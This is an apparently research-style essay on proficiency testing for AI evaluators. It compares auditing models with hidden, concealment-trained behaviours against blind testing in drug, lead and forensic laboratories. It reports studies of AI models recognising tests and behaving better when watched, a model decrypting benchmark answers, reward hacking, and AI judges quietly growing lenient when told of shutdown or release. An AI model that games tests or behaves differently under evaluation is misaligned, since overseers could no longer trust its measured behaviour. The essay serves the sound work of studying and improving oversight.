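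Tools that examine a model's internals also transferred poorly. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. After the stronger concealment training, they lowered it slightly below the rate with chat alone. On the hardest group, models trained on transcripts with the stronger concealment training, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in 2025, gave little benefit on any group.

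Overfitting probably explains part of this, because the researchers had developed the tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the milder concealment training. But the stronger training also produced models that are harder to audit, and any tool might do worse on them. The internal tools also did not help much on models trained on transcripts with the milder concealment, although six of the 12 development models were of that kind.

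Two cases are suggestive. The agent found a bias against AI regulation, one of the six behaviours used to develop the tools, in 8 of 16 attempts with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them. A bias in favour of Anthropic's researchers was not among the six, and none of the internal tools helped to find it. But a tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation helped the agent find it in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. So some success carries over to new behaviours, at least when the recipe is familiar.

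### Same behaviour, different recipe

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, isolated the effect of the training method. They implanted three harmless habits in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They trained each habit with seven methods, adjusted so that every version showed the habit about equally often. Then they tried four tools that read or manipulate a model's internal activity.

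How easily the tools found a habit depended strongly on how the researchers had implanted it. The ranking of these methods by difficulty changed from one habit to another, and also when the researchers used a different base model, so an organiser can't just measure how difficult each method is and correct for it. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the variation wasn't just noise, though the researchers could check this for only one habit.

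Szablewski and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a new "student" model learns the habit by imitating the answers of a "teacher" model that already has it. Using a tool that describes a model's activity in words, an investigator identified the habit in 41.1% of cases in the original models and 16.3% in the students. The figure was only 5.6% for students whose teacher had learned by comparing better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The researchers suggest that the teachers had absorbed the odd style of their training data, while the students saw only the teachers' ordinary answers.

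Most of the good results also depended on comparing the altered model with the original. An evaluator of a real frontier model often has no version from before the suspicious behaviour appeared. An organiser that supplies both versions of its reference model is therefore testing an easier job than the evaluator's real one.

All these models were tiny by current standards and their habits were benign, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an evaluator would find a concealed ability to help with weapons. The more general result probably transfers, since AuditBench found large differences between recipes in models about 70 times as large.

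Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that crude training recipes can make a test too hard as well as too easy. They examined 80 released models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to reply only yes or no and had damaged their general ability to hold a conversation, so a model asked to explain a decision might give no reasons.

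When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with DPO, their conversational ability recovered. The logit lens, a tool that reads likely output words from a model partway through its computation, got better at revealing the rule in the models that had recovered most. Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in 19 of the models from Szablewski's group, where the logit lens revealed more the closer a model was to its undamaged original. An evaluator may therefore fail on a broken model for a reason that would never arise with a real one.

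### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to use new tasks in every round. A blood sample gets used up in testing, but an evaluator with a copy of a reference model can keep examining it for years. AuditBench notes, in discussing earlier auditing games, that human participants can't repeat a game once they know the answer. The organiser could keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators question it remotely, but this would rule out tools that need access to the model's internals.

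New tasks are of limited use if only the hidden behaviour changes. US laboratories get fresh samples in every round of proficiency testing, but the substances stay the same and their concentrations stay in the range that is easy to measure. Likewise, an evaluator that has learned to prompt a model to reproduce leftover training documents will do well on new behaviours that are also implanted by training on documents.

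So the organiser has to vary the recipe as well. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many ways, including distilled ones, with the behaviour equally strong in each, and not drawing conclusions from any single model. Wang and colleagues would add checks that the model still converses and reasons like the original. Following Lazear, the organiser could publish a long list of possible recipes without saying which it will use next. A small new institute would then know what to study, and a large one couldn't rely on a single technique. It would also be sensible to keep a few recipes unpublished, as a second test like Kentucky's. If scores on the published recipes rise for three years while scores on the unpublished ones stay flat, the evaluators have been learning the test.

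Variation makes the scores harder to compare. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. If an organiser switched from the easiest group to the hardest between rounds, every evaluator would seem to have become much worse. An organiser with thousands of participants could estimate each round's difficulty from the results, but one with about ten could hardly tell whether the round was harder or the evaluators had performed worse. It could use several recipes in each round and report the results separately, but that would mean more work for everyone. Nobody knows which recipe, if any, resembles the way a dangerous ability would arise in a frontier model.

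Publishing retired tasks would let outsiders check the organiser's answers and find faulty tasks. It is best to publish late, because a published reference model is also excellent practice material. But evaluators may learn less if they have to wait for their results. Peterson and colleagues would ideally give laboratories their results within an hour or two, while they can still find out what went wrong, and think results that arrive weeks later may have little value for this. An organiser could tell each evaluator immediately what it had missed, and publish the model and its training data only after retiring the recipe.

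Even that reveals something, since an evaluator that knows what it missed can immediately start tuning its tools. Some tasks, such as those that contain details of weapons, could never be published, so outsiders would have to trust the organiser about the right answer.

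## How AI evaluators could recognise test tasks and treat them specially

AI researchers already worry about tests being too easy to recognise, though usually by the model under test rather than by the evaluator. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

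In a proficiency test, the evaluator is being tested too. Its staff or software may notice that a model came from a test organiser and examine it with more care than usual. Writing conversations so realistic that the model never suspects a test doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator's staff may already know from the first email where the model came from.

Nobody has yet seen an AI evaluator recognise a test task, but the likely cues follow from how evaluators work and how an organiser would have to build its tasks.

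### What would give a test task away

The first cue is how the task arrives. A real model normally comes from a developer the evaluator already deals with. Somebody has negotiated access and signed an agreement, and the model's release date sets the deadline. A reference model has none of these unless the organiser invents them. Similarly, a proficiency sample sent to a clinical laboratory has no real patient or requesting doctor.

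A busy laboratory clerk might overlook such a tube among thousands, but an AI evaluator sees far fewer cases. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or about one every three or four weeks. At that rate, the staff probably know the background of every model they examine, and would notice one with no known background.

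Timing is another cue. Like the clinical scheme, a scheme for AI evaluators would probably run in announced rounds, since institutes have to reserve staff and computers. Even an unannounced round might not stay secret for long. If ten institutes that talk regularly all received an unfamiliar model in the same week, one phone call between two of them would reveal that it was a test.

Evaluators could also recognise a test from the model itself. An organiser would usually start from a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public, and train the hidden behaviour into it. The research models described earlier had between one billion and about 70 billion parameters, while real frontier models are generally much larger. Staff who have worked with the Llama or Qwen models might recognise one from its style, or compare its weights with the published ones and be certain. Laboratory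 staff can recognise a test sample in much the same way when the serum is freeze-dried. A larger starting model would be more realistic but cost the organiser more, and the evaluator could still identify it.

A test task also needs an answer that the organiser can mark, but evaluators' ordinary questions are often less clear-cut. If the organiser leaves out every debatable transcript, the evaluator could recognise the batch as a test because all its cases are clear, like New York's ideal fungal specimens. The organiser could include a few debatable transcripts without scoring them.

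An evaluator's staff could use two of the questions that *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) puts to AI models just as well to recognise test tasks. The first is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like, and the second is whether a subtly wrong answer would cause anyone concrete harm. For a test task, the answers are yes and no respectively.

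### Traces of the training

Training that plants a hidden behaviour can leave a cue inside the model itself, which doesn't depend on word of mouth or documents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 reference models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models were made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new material, and most of the designs came from other researchers. Twenty models were trained to treat false facts as true, six were trained on bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six were trained to conceal a secret word, and one was trained to express a love of cats.

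The method compares a model before and after the fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour.
2. Record the activity in a middle layer at the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, subtract one version from the other, and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into words with a tool called Patchscope.
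4. Add an amplified copy of the difference to the altered model's activity while it answers everyday questions, and see what it writes.

Even on random web text, between 20% and 80% of the words that Patchscope produced from the differences were relevant to the training material, which suggests that the fine-tuning affected more than the planted subject. When the difference was amplified, the model fine-tuned to favour cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about "cozy cat coffee".

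Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model's training had been about. Other agents could only chat with the two versions.

| What the agent had | Share of models where it found the broad subject | Share where it also found most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
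| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agents had to identify a model's training, which isn't quite the same as recognising a proficiency test. But an evaluator that finds signs of cake recipes in a model's reaction to random web text can infer that the model isn't an ordinary product, because the broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. Such a trace is therefore a good cue for the evaluator. It is dangerous for the organiser because it reveals both that the model is a test sample and what the evaluator is supposed to find.

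The method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison. An organiser that builds on a public model can't really withhold one, since the evaluator can download it. The earlier version needn't be the one immediately before the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also compared some of the false-fact models with the raw model from before any chat training, and the agents did about equally well.

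### Attempts to remove the traces

Minder and colleagues suspected that the models had overfitted to training material that was all about one subject, so they mixed in unrelated web text. Even one part web text to ten parts original material weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, none of the agents identified the broad subject on average. Unfortunately, the mixed training also tended to instil the false facts less firmly, most noticeably in a small Llama model. An organiser that mixes in too much web text may disguise the test model well but leave little in it for evaluators to find.

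Later work has made this remedy look less dependable. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed in equal parts. In eight comparisons using a tool that describes a model's activity in words, mixing made the behaviour much harder to find in two, much easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

A method called integrated training worked better than adding the behaviour at the end. It rewrites or adds to the data in one stage of the model's original training, so the model learns the behaviour along with everything else. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to read. Integrated training costs far more, though, and requires the original training data, which most developers don't publish. Distillation gave results at least as good with less computing.

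Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a medical model, and found that mixing chat data into the training can create a new trace. In all six comparisons, adding chat data made the models' reasoning style easier to tell from the original's. With one data set, 11.1% of the reasoning texts used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model, a difference a person could notice without special tools.

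The same models' internal activity on random text had almost no readable traces, even without mixing. Wang and colleagues had trained these models only to choose certain answers to medical questions, whereas the cake models that learned from invented documents still had clear traces. The researchers recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then blending the altered model's weights with the original's. In one model, a blend with 80% altered weights showed the bias as often as before and was more natural. At 60% or less, the bias became too weak to count.

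So careful training can remove some of the traces, but an organiser can only check for traces it knows how to detect. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the two models' output probabilities instead of their internal activity. The method also found cake-related words from a false-fact model and words like "kitten" from the cat-loving one, which had been trained only on lists of numbers. An evaluator with a newer tool than the organiser's could still recognise the test.

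### When the examiner is an AI agent

Evaluators increasingly leave parts of an assessment to AI agents, which may interview the model, run experiments on it or grade the transcripts. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who tried such agents wanted to know whether the agents used current attack techniques, whether their suggestions were becoming repetitive and how reliable their detections were. The study recommends evaluating the agents periodically, which amounts to proficiency testing, but an agent may recognise the test even if the evaluator's staff don't.

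Current models are good at recognising tests when asked to. Li and colleagues, who worked with the British institute, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best.

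Models mention being tested much less often unprompted than when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the British institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Over the same period, the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who read only the transcripts would have concluded that recognition was declining.

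This may explain why other recent figures are so uneven. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in under 5% of their written reasoning, whatever the conditions. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled robots. Those with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes with a hazardous task and 6% of the longer ones. Summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no such suspicion. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within months.

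Tools that read a model's internal activity give higher figures. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three slightly older models. As cheema points out, Anthropic didn't say how large the effect on behaviour was, or in which direction.

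Recognising a test doesn't always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that and controlling it are separate abilities. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their behaviour, but telling them what the evaluation was measuring changed it a lot, for better or worse depending on whether the information was correct.

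Fable 5.2 may respond more strongly than Fable 5.1 to being told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment with one coding task. When a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share only fell from 57% to 53%. This evidence is tentative, but the change resembles special handling, in which workers behave better when they know that somebody is checking.

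All of these figures describe models under test, so they are only indirect evidence about models working as examiners. Recognition could be harder for an examiner because its routine work is testing other models, so everything it handles looks like a test. To recognise a proficiency test, an examiner would have to tell an ordinary assessment from one whose organiser already knows the answer, and no study appears to have measured how well models do that.

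An agent with internet access might look the answer up. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), a model that was supposed to find obscure facts on the web in some cases worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Similarly, an auditing agent could search for a published reference model's unusual opinions about cake and find the paper that describes them.

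The most direct evidence on examiners comes from AI judges. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three models grade the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, first with neutral instructions and then with a sentence about the consequences of the scores. In one version, the model that had written the responses would be retrained if it scored low. In another, it would be shut down if it scored low, and in a third, it would be released to millions of users if it scored high.

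The judges mostly became more lenient. With neutral instructions, one DeepSeek model rated 33.1% of borderline responses to a set of harmful requests as unsafe. When it was told that high scores would lead to release, it rated 23.3% as unsafe. A keyword search of 4,560 of its reasoning texts found no mention of the consequences.

Gupta and colleagues overstate the pattern when they count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, because the count includes ties, some of them in cases where the judge had called nothing unsafe and so couldn't become more lenient. The effect on borderline responses is more convincing. These judges are old by current standards, and nobody told them that they were being tested themselves. Still, a sentence unrelated to the responses changed the grades, and reading the judge's reasoning wouldn't have revealed it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that a text's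 stated origin can also change an AI judge's verdict without the judge acknowledging it, so an organiser's name on a task might affect the verdict too.

The evaluator can run an AI examiner on the same task a hundred times with the organiser's name and a hundred times without, and compare the results. A laboratory can't do this with a human analyst, because it can't make her forget a sample she has just measured.

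### The same auditor with a different briefing

An AI agent can do better on a test task without recognising it as a test, because the people who run it gave it a better briefing. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this could matter. The study used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario to provoke bad behaviour in a second model, the target, and further models grade the result from 1 to 10. Two auditors and two targets made four pairs, and each pair went through 20 audits for each combination of behaviour and briefing, with up to 60 turns per audit.

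Some auditors received only standard instructions and a description of the behaviour. Others could also browse a real piece of software for inspiration, or read transcripts of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. The researchers looked for three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions, giving in to a user's bad idea, and reward hacking, which here meant using improper workarounds on impossible coding tasks.

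The briefing greatly changed the scores for reward hacking. The transcripts raised scores in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The software lowered them in the two pairs where they had room to fall, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. An evaluator could have reported that the same model cheats readily or hardly at all, depending on what its auditor had read beforehand.

Slater and colleagues had included a summary of the benchmark to explain the transcripts, and giving auditors the summary alone produced most of the increase. The transcripts' effect disappeared when the instructions were worded differently, and neither the transcripts nor the summary consistently affected the other two behaviours. This is evidence that an audit's result can depend on details an evaluator might not think worth recording, rather than a general recipe for better audits.

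A proficiency test would almost inevitably come with its own briefing, because the organiser has to explain what counts as an answer. That explanation may help the auditor just as the benchmark summary did, even though nobody intends it as special handling. For the score to predict performance on routine work, the organiser would have to say no more about the reference model than developers usually say about their own models, and the evaluator would have to pass on no more than usual to its agent.

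### What extra effort buys

Once an evaluator recognises a test, the simplest thing it can do is try more often. Models don't respond in the same way every time, so a dangerous ability may appear in only some attempts. If it appears in a share p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the ability appears | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
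|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attempts | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% of attempts | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% of attempts | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an evaluator makes fifty attempts on each test task but only ten on each question in its routine work. If the organiser sends ten reference models whose dangerous abilities appear in 5% of attempts, the evaluator will detect those abilities in about nine of them. With the ten attempts it makes in routine work, it would detect them in about four. Another country that relied on the evaluator's score would think it misses about one such model in ten, when in routine work it misses about six.

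Like the laboratory that measures each test sample four times, the evaluator reports a genuine result that its routine work can't match. The extra work may be a heavier burden for an evaluator, because a laboratory already makes thousands of measurements and hardly notices a few more. In this example, an evaluator that examines 15 models a year and takes three tests would spend as many attempts on the tests as on the models, but it might still think a good score is worth the money.

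More attempts help only if they vary whatever the ability depends on. For example, an ability might appear every time with one phrasing in twenty and never with the others. An evaluator that picks one phrasing at random and repeats it fifty times has only a 5% chance of finding the ability. Using fifty different phrasings raises the chance to about 92%, but writing good ones takes skill or a capable agent.

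Extra attempts also produce more false alarms. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless attempt in a hundred, an evaluator that accepts a single flag as proof will wrongly flag about 10% of harmless models after ten attempts and 39% after fifty. An organiser that includes a few harmless models in each round would notice these false alarms. They hardly matter for some abilities, because success is easy to confirm. For example, if a model breaks into a practice computer, the evaluator can check that it retrieved the secret file stored there.

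The results from Minder and colleagues suggest that better tools can help more than extra attempts. Agents that could send more prompts got better grades, but chat-only agents with fifty prompts identified the subject in 39% of the models, while agents with the activation differences identified it in 82% without sending any prompts. An evaluator that saves its best tool or its most experienced researcher for the test would therefore do much better on it without making more attempts.

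The organiser can correct for repeated attempts more easily than for the use of more skilled staff. It could require evaluators to report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, just as a laboratory could report the spread of its measurements along with the mean. If the organiser knows that the ability appears in 5% of attempts and that the evaluator normally makes ten, it can calculate that the evaluator would normally have a 40% chance of seeing the ability at least once. This works only if the evaluator's records are honest and it has a normal number of attempts, and an institute may well make fifty for a major new model and five for a minor update.

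### Asking for help

The counterpart of referral would be having someone else solve the test task, such as another institute, a contractor, a developer or a stronger AI model. Banning all of this, as the US bans referral between laboratories, would be simple, but it would also prohibit much of evaluators' normal work.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes close work with developers, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. In May 2026 the institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings. It also had outside support when it rebuilt its own security. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people. The institute paused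 its highest-risk cyber tests and worked with the National Cyber Security Centre before resuming most of its work. Some of this help concerns the conditions for testing more than the findings, but the two may be hard to separate in practice, because an expert who helps design a cyberattack test has already influenced its possible findings.

AI models make the boundary even less clear. An evaluator whose auditing agent runs on a commercial model sends part of every assessment to another organisation's computers. Read literally, a rule against sending test tasks elsewhere for analysis would forbid the evaluator from using its ordinary software. The evaluator may also need help from the company that provides the model. When Slater and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to look for harmful compliance, the model's safeguards blocked the audits in two of the three conditions, and they had to exclude its audits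 for that behaviour from their analysis. An evaluator in the same position might ask the company to relax the safeguards, and should be allowed to do this for a test task if it routinely does so for other assessments.

Asking the developer of the model under examination for help is a harder case. In routine work, a developer might explain how it trained the model or supply an earlier version. The developer of a reference model is the test's organiser, so the same requests amount to asking the examiner for the answers. The evaluator then faces a version of the conflict that US laboratories had over confirmatory testing. The US solution is to stop work on the test sample at the point where a patient's sample would leave the laboratory. This works when the laboratory does its own part first. It works less well when outside partners contribute from the first day, because the institute never does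 routine work without them.

It would make more sense to allow evaluators only the help they get in their routine work. Each evaluator could declare beforehand which people and AI models it consults and at what stage, and keep records that the organiser can compare with the declaration. The score would then reflect the evaluator's work together with that help. Participants should still be forbidden to compare answers before the deadline, because one could copy another's answer without examining anything.

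This rule would exclude some help that an evaluator could easily get for a test but couldn't get when examining real models. An evaluator can send a reference model to a foreign institute without much risk, but its government would be very unlikely to let it send a secret national model there. If other countries are meant to use the score to judge how well the evaluator examines secret models, the foreign institute can't help with the test either.

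Even permitted help can make a set of scores misleading. If six of ten institutes use the same contractor or AI model to find hidden behaviours, their good scores may reflect the skill of that one helper, and all six will miss any behaviour the helper can't find.

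## How blind tests are run and where they fail

Special handling starts when an examiner recognises a test, so one remedy is to disguise the test. The US military was already doing this in the 1970s, after it began testing service members' urine for drugs. According to the National Laboratory Certification Program's *A “Personal” History of Drug Testing* (2020), the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology sent test samples to field commands every month. Each command moved them into the containers it was then using, labelled them like its own samples and sent them to the laboratory mixed in with the rest.

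To run a blind test, the organiser has to make a convincing sample, find a genuine client to submit it and invent the paperwork. The organiser then has to get the result back from the client and keep the false case out of any real records. This was easier for the military, because it could order its clients to take part and there was hardly any paperwork to forge, since samples travelled with little more than a list of names.

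Disguising the test samples didn't stop the laboratories from working towards the score. The scheme rated them by how small an amount of each drug they could detect, and they came to take pride in detecting the smallest amounts. They had no common cut-off, and the National Laboratory Certification Program considers this competition a major factor in their reporting of false positives. This left service members worse off, even though the laboratories may have treated test samples exactly like service members' samples.

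### Finding clients for a lead test

In 1998 EPA tried blind testing on laboratories that measure lead in household dust and paint. The laboratories already took a regular open test. Many of their clients are small firms of lead inspectors, who wipe up dust or collect paint chips in people's homes and send them in for analysis. EPA needed some of these inspectors to include test samples among their own.

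EPA had trouble recruiting clients. A notice in a trade paper brought eight replies. Recruiters then contacted 55 firms, of which 21 were interested and 10 were not. The other 24 couldn't be reached, had gone out of business or stopped answering. Some inspectors didn't see what they would gain, although they relied on the laboratories' results. Some agreed to take part only after EPA offered to pay the laboratory's fees for the test samples. EPA eventually signed up 19 clients, including two state health departments. Five of them never sent the empty containers EPA had asked for and two never reported a usable result, which left 12 clients and 12 laboratories.

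The blind samples came from the same batches as a round of the open test that the laboratories had taken about a month earlier, so each laboratory had already measured the material once, knowing it was a test. EPA's contractor put more of it into the clients' own containers. The clients added their own labels and submitted the samples in three rounds over the next few months. EPA judged the blind results by the limits from the open round.

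| Material | Limits | Standard deviation, open round | Standard deviation, blind rounds | Blind results outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust, lower level | 94–164 µg | 10.1 | 24.5–39.4 | 10 of 82 |
| Dust, higher level | 199–345 µg | 19.8 | 43.7–81.6 | 8 of 82 |
| Paint | 0.53–0.76% lead | 0.056 | 0.124–0.340 | 11 of 93 |

All 31 open results were acceptable, but 29 of the 257 blind ones (about 11%) were not. The blind results were less consistent than the open ones, but their average stayed close to the target, so the laboratories weren't reading consistently high or low. We would expect this pattern if they had repeated their measurements or taken extra care in the open test, since both mainly reduce random error.

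For dust, the spread of results was 2.2 to 4.1 times as large in the blind rounds as in the open one. Without the 12 most extreme results, it was still about twice as large for dust, but the difference for paint disappeared. The remaining difference for dust was statistically significant when EPA analysed the logarithms of the results but not when it analysed the results themselves.

The result for errors outside the limits is also weaker than it looks, because the errors weren't independent. A laboratory that got one sample badly wrong often got the others in that round wrong too, and one laboratory was the main reason for the very wide spread of dust results in the first blind round. If errors were independent and 11% of open results had also been unacceptable, all 31 would have passed only about 2.5% of the time, but clustered errors make that outcome more likely. So the pilot is decent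 evidence that some laboratories do worse when they don't know they are being tested, but with 12 laboratories it can't show how common this is.

The limits came from an open test, in which all 118 laboratories knew they were being tested. The organisers had set the limits three standard deviations either side of the laboratories' average. If many of the laboratories took extra care, the limits were tighter than routine work could be expected to meet. EPA nevertheless argued against relaxing the limits just because laboratories do worse on blind samples, and suggested basing them on how laboratories typically perform in a blind test.

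### Powdered paint and fictional floors

The organisers of the open test grind paint to a powder so that every portion is identical, whereas inspectors send in chips, often with pieces of the wall still attached. To disguise this difference, EPA told its clients to describe the powder as paint removed from brick or concrete, or as dust contaminated by paint. If the laboratories had recognised the powder as a test sample and taken special care, they should have made fewer errors on paint than on dust. Their error rates were similar (12% on paint and 11% on dust), so perhaps they believed the descriptions.

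EPA didn't try to disguise its soil test samples. They weigh about a gram, while inspectors typically send in 5 to 10 grams, and full-sized samples would have cost too much. The test dust came on a thin towelette, but many inspectors used baby wipes, which are thicker and smell different, so EPA excluded those inspectors from the dust part of the pilot.

Paperwork and shipping also caused problems. Clients had to make up a place where they had collected each sample, and some also made up the area they had wiped. The laboratory then divided the amount of lead by this area and reported the result per square foot. To work out the total lead in the sample, EPA's contractor had to phone the client, often several times, to ask what area it had made up. One client had no real samples to send that month, so it added blanks to the batch and asked EPA to pay for analysing those as well. Two parcels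 of test samples went missing. Another client gave its results by phone, but the sample numbers didn't match, so EPA discarded the results.

Problems like these can make a laboratory look worse than it is. If a client copies down the wrong unit, the organiser sees a very inaccurate result and can't tell who made the mistake without seeing the laboratory's own report. EPA obtained these reports for the most extreme results and corrected several. An organiser that wants to keep testing the same laboratory has to be more careful, because a call from a test provider about a particular sample reveals that the sample was a test.

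### Planting cases in a crime laboratory

An institution that runs blind tests on its own laboratory avoids some of these difficulties. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, began planting false cases among its analysts' work in 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts and reports to senior management, prepares the cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works and gives results up to the end of 2018.

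Each false case needs a number from the police records system, a suspect's name from a fake-name website, an address from an online map and the name of a police officer. Several officers have let the quality division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer each time, because an analyst may call with a question, and an officer who didn't know about the case would reveal that it was false.

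The evidence depends on the section of the laboratory.

| Section | What the quality division plants | Cases completed | Cases spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | Blood with a known alcohol level, in the kit that police use for drunk drivers | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | Drugs the police were going to destroy, or purchased drugs mixed with other substances | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | Staff members' prints on police cards | 107 | 1 |
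| Fingerprint processing | Cans, tools and other objects that staff have handled | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | Bullets and cartridge cases from guns that are due for destruction or in the laboratory's collection | 25 | 3 |
| DNA | Staff members' saliva or purchased body fluids, on swabs or objects such as knives | 16 | 0 |
| Phones, audio and video | Phones, tablets and recordings with known contents | 14 | 0 |

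Keeping these cases out of real records takes some planning. The administrator of the local fingerprint database let the laboratory enter five sets of staff prints under false names. But all staff are also in the state and national databases under their real names, and a search there could link a colleague to a made-up burglary. The quality division therefore invents only property crimes and other non-violent offences, because the laboratory's procedure for these is to search only the local database.

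For DNA, the laboratory compares each unknown profile with an internal list that includes staff and purchased samples, to keep those profiles out of the national database, so the blind test can't cover the database search. Police normally enter cartridge cases into a national ballistics database before the laboratory receives them. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, planted cartridge cases skip this step but arrive packaged as if they had gone through it.

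By 2018 the laboratory aimed to plant cases equal to 5% of each section's usual monthly output, or about 30 a month in seized drugs and one in firearms. That year it spent roughly $30,000 on supplies, nearly all of it on blood tubes, and about $28,000 on open tests from outside providers. Staff time probably costs much more than either. Five people share the work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

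### What the analysts noticed

Analysts spotted 51 of the 861 cases in the table, or about 6%. They identified some of the blood kits because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality division's staff started writing messily or with the wrong hand. On another occasion, several kits with consecutive case numbers ended up in the same batch.

Analysts discovered more blind tests in seized drugs than in any other discipline. In one case, two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same material at the same time and noticed that their spectra were almost identical. Supervisors now assign blind drug tests to analysts who don't sit next to each other. The drugs purchased for the tests also looked different from the ones sold on Houston's streets, which analysts see every day.

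Small details can reveal that a case is a blind test. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another thought the bullets looked "too clean". A third said that a gun "smelled familiar", and she was right that the case was a test, although she had never examined that gun. A fingerprint analyst became suspicious of a crowbar because it had prints where nobody using it would hold it. In another case, the quality division had forgotten that its own name was on the list of people who had handled the evidence.

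Many of these clues had nothing to do with the sample itself, and an organiser could hardly have predicted all of them. The laboratory learned about them from its analysts, who get a Starbucks gift card if they correctly identify a planted case and explain how, and pay $1 if they are wrong. This is a sensible way to learn how the disguise fails, but it also made the analysts much more alert to possible tests, when the programme wants them to forget about being tested. Some may also have noticed a test without reporting it, so 6% is a minimum.

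### What a perfect score is worth

The laboratory judged the results satisfactory in every case completed by the end of 2018. For toxicology, this is strong evidence of a low error rate. If the true rate were above 0.8%, at least one error would have turned up in the 381 cases about 95% of the time. With only 16 DNA cases, the same calculation rules out only error rates above 17%.

The criteria for a "satisfactory" result are also fairly lenient. In fingerprint processing, a case passes even if the analyst finds no prints, as long as they used the right sequence of techniques, because a touched object may not have usable prints on it. And when a result was not what the quality division expected, the division always concluded that its own preparation was to blame. For example, when an analyst found methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, the division decided that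 it had contaminated the sample. That is quite plausible, since contamination is easy and an analyst is unlikely to invent a second drug, but the same institution made the sample, analysed it and decided who was wrong.

The programme also found two faults that didn't count against the score. An analyst recovered only parts of the text messages on a phone because of their format. In a drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprints, and the drug analysis went ahead without them. The laboratory changed its procedures after each fault. An open test consisting of a sample and an answer sheet would not have tested whether staff notice such a request.

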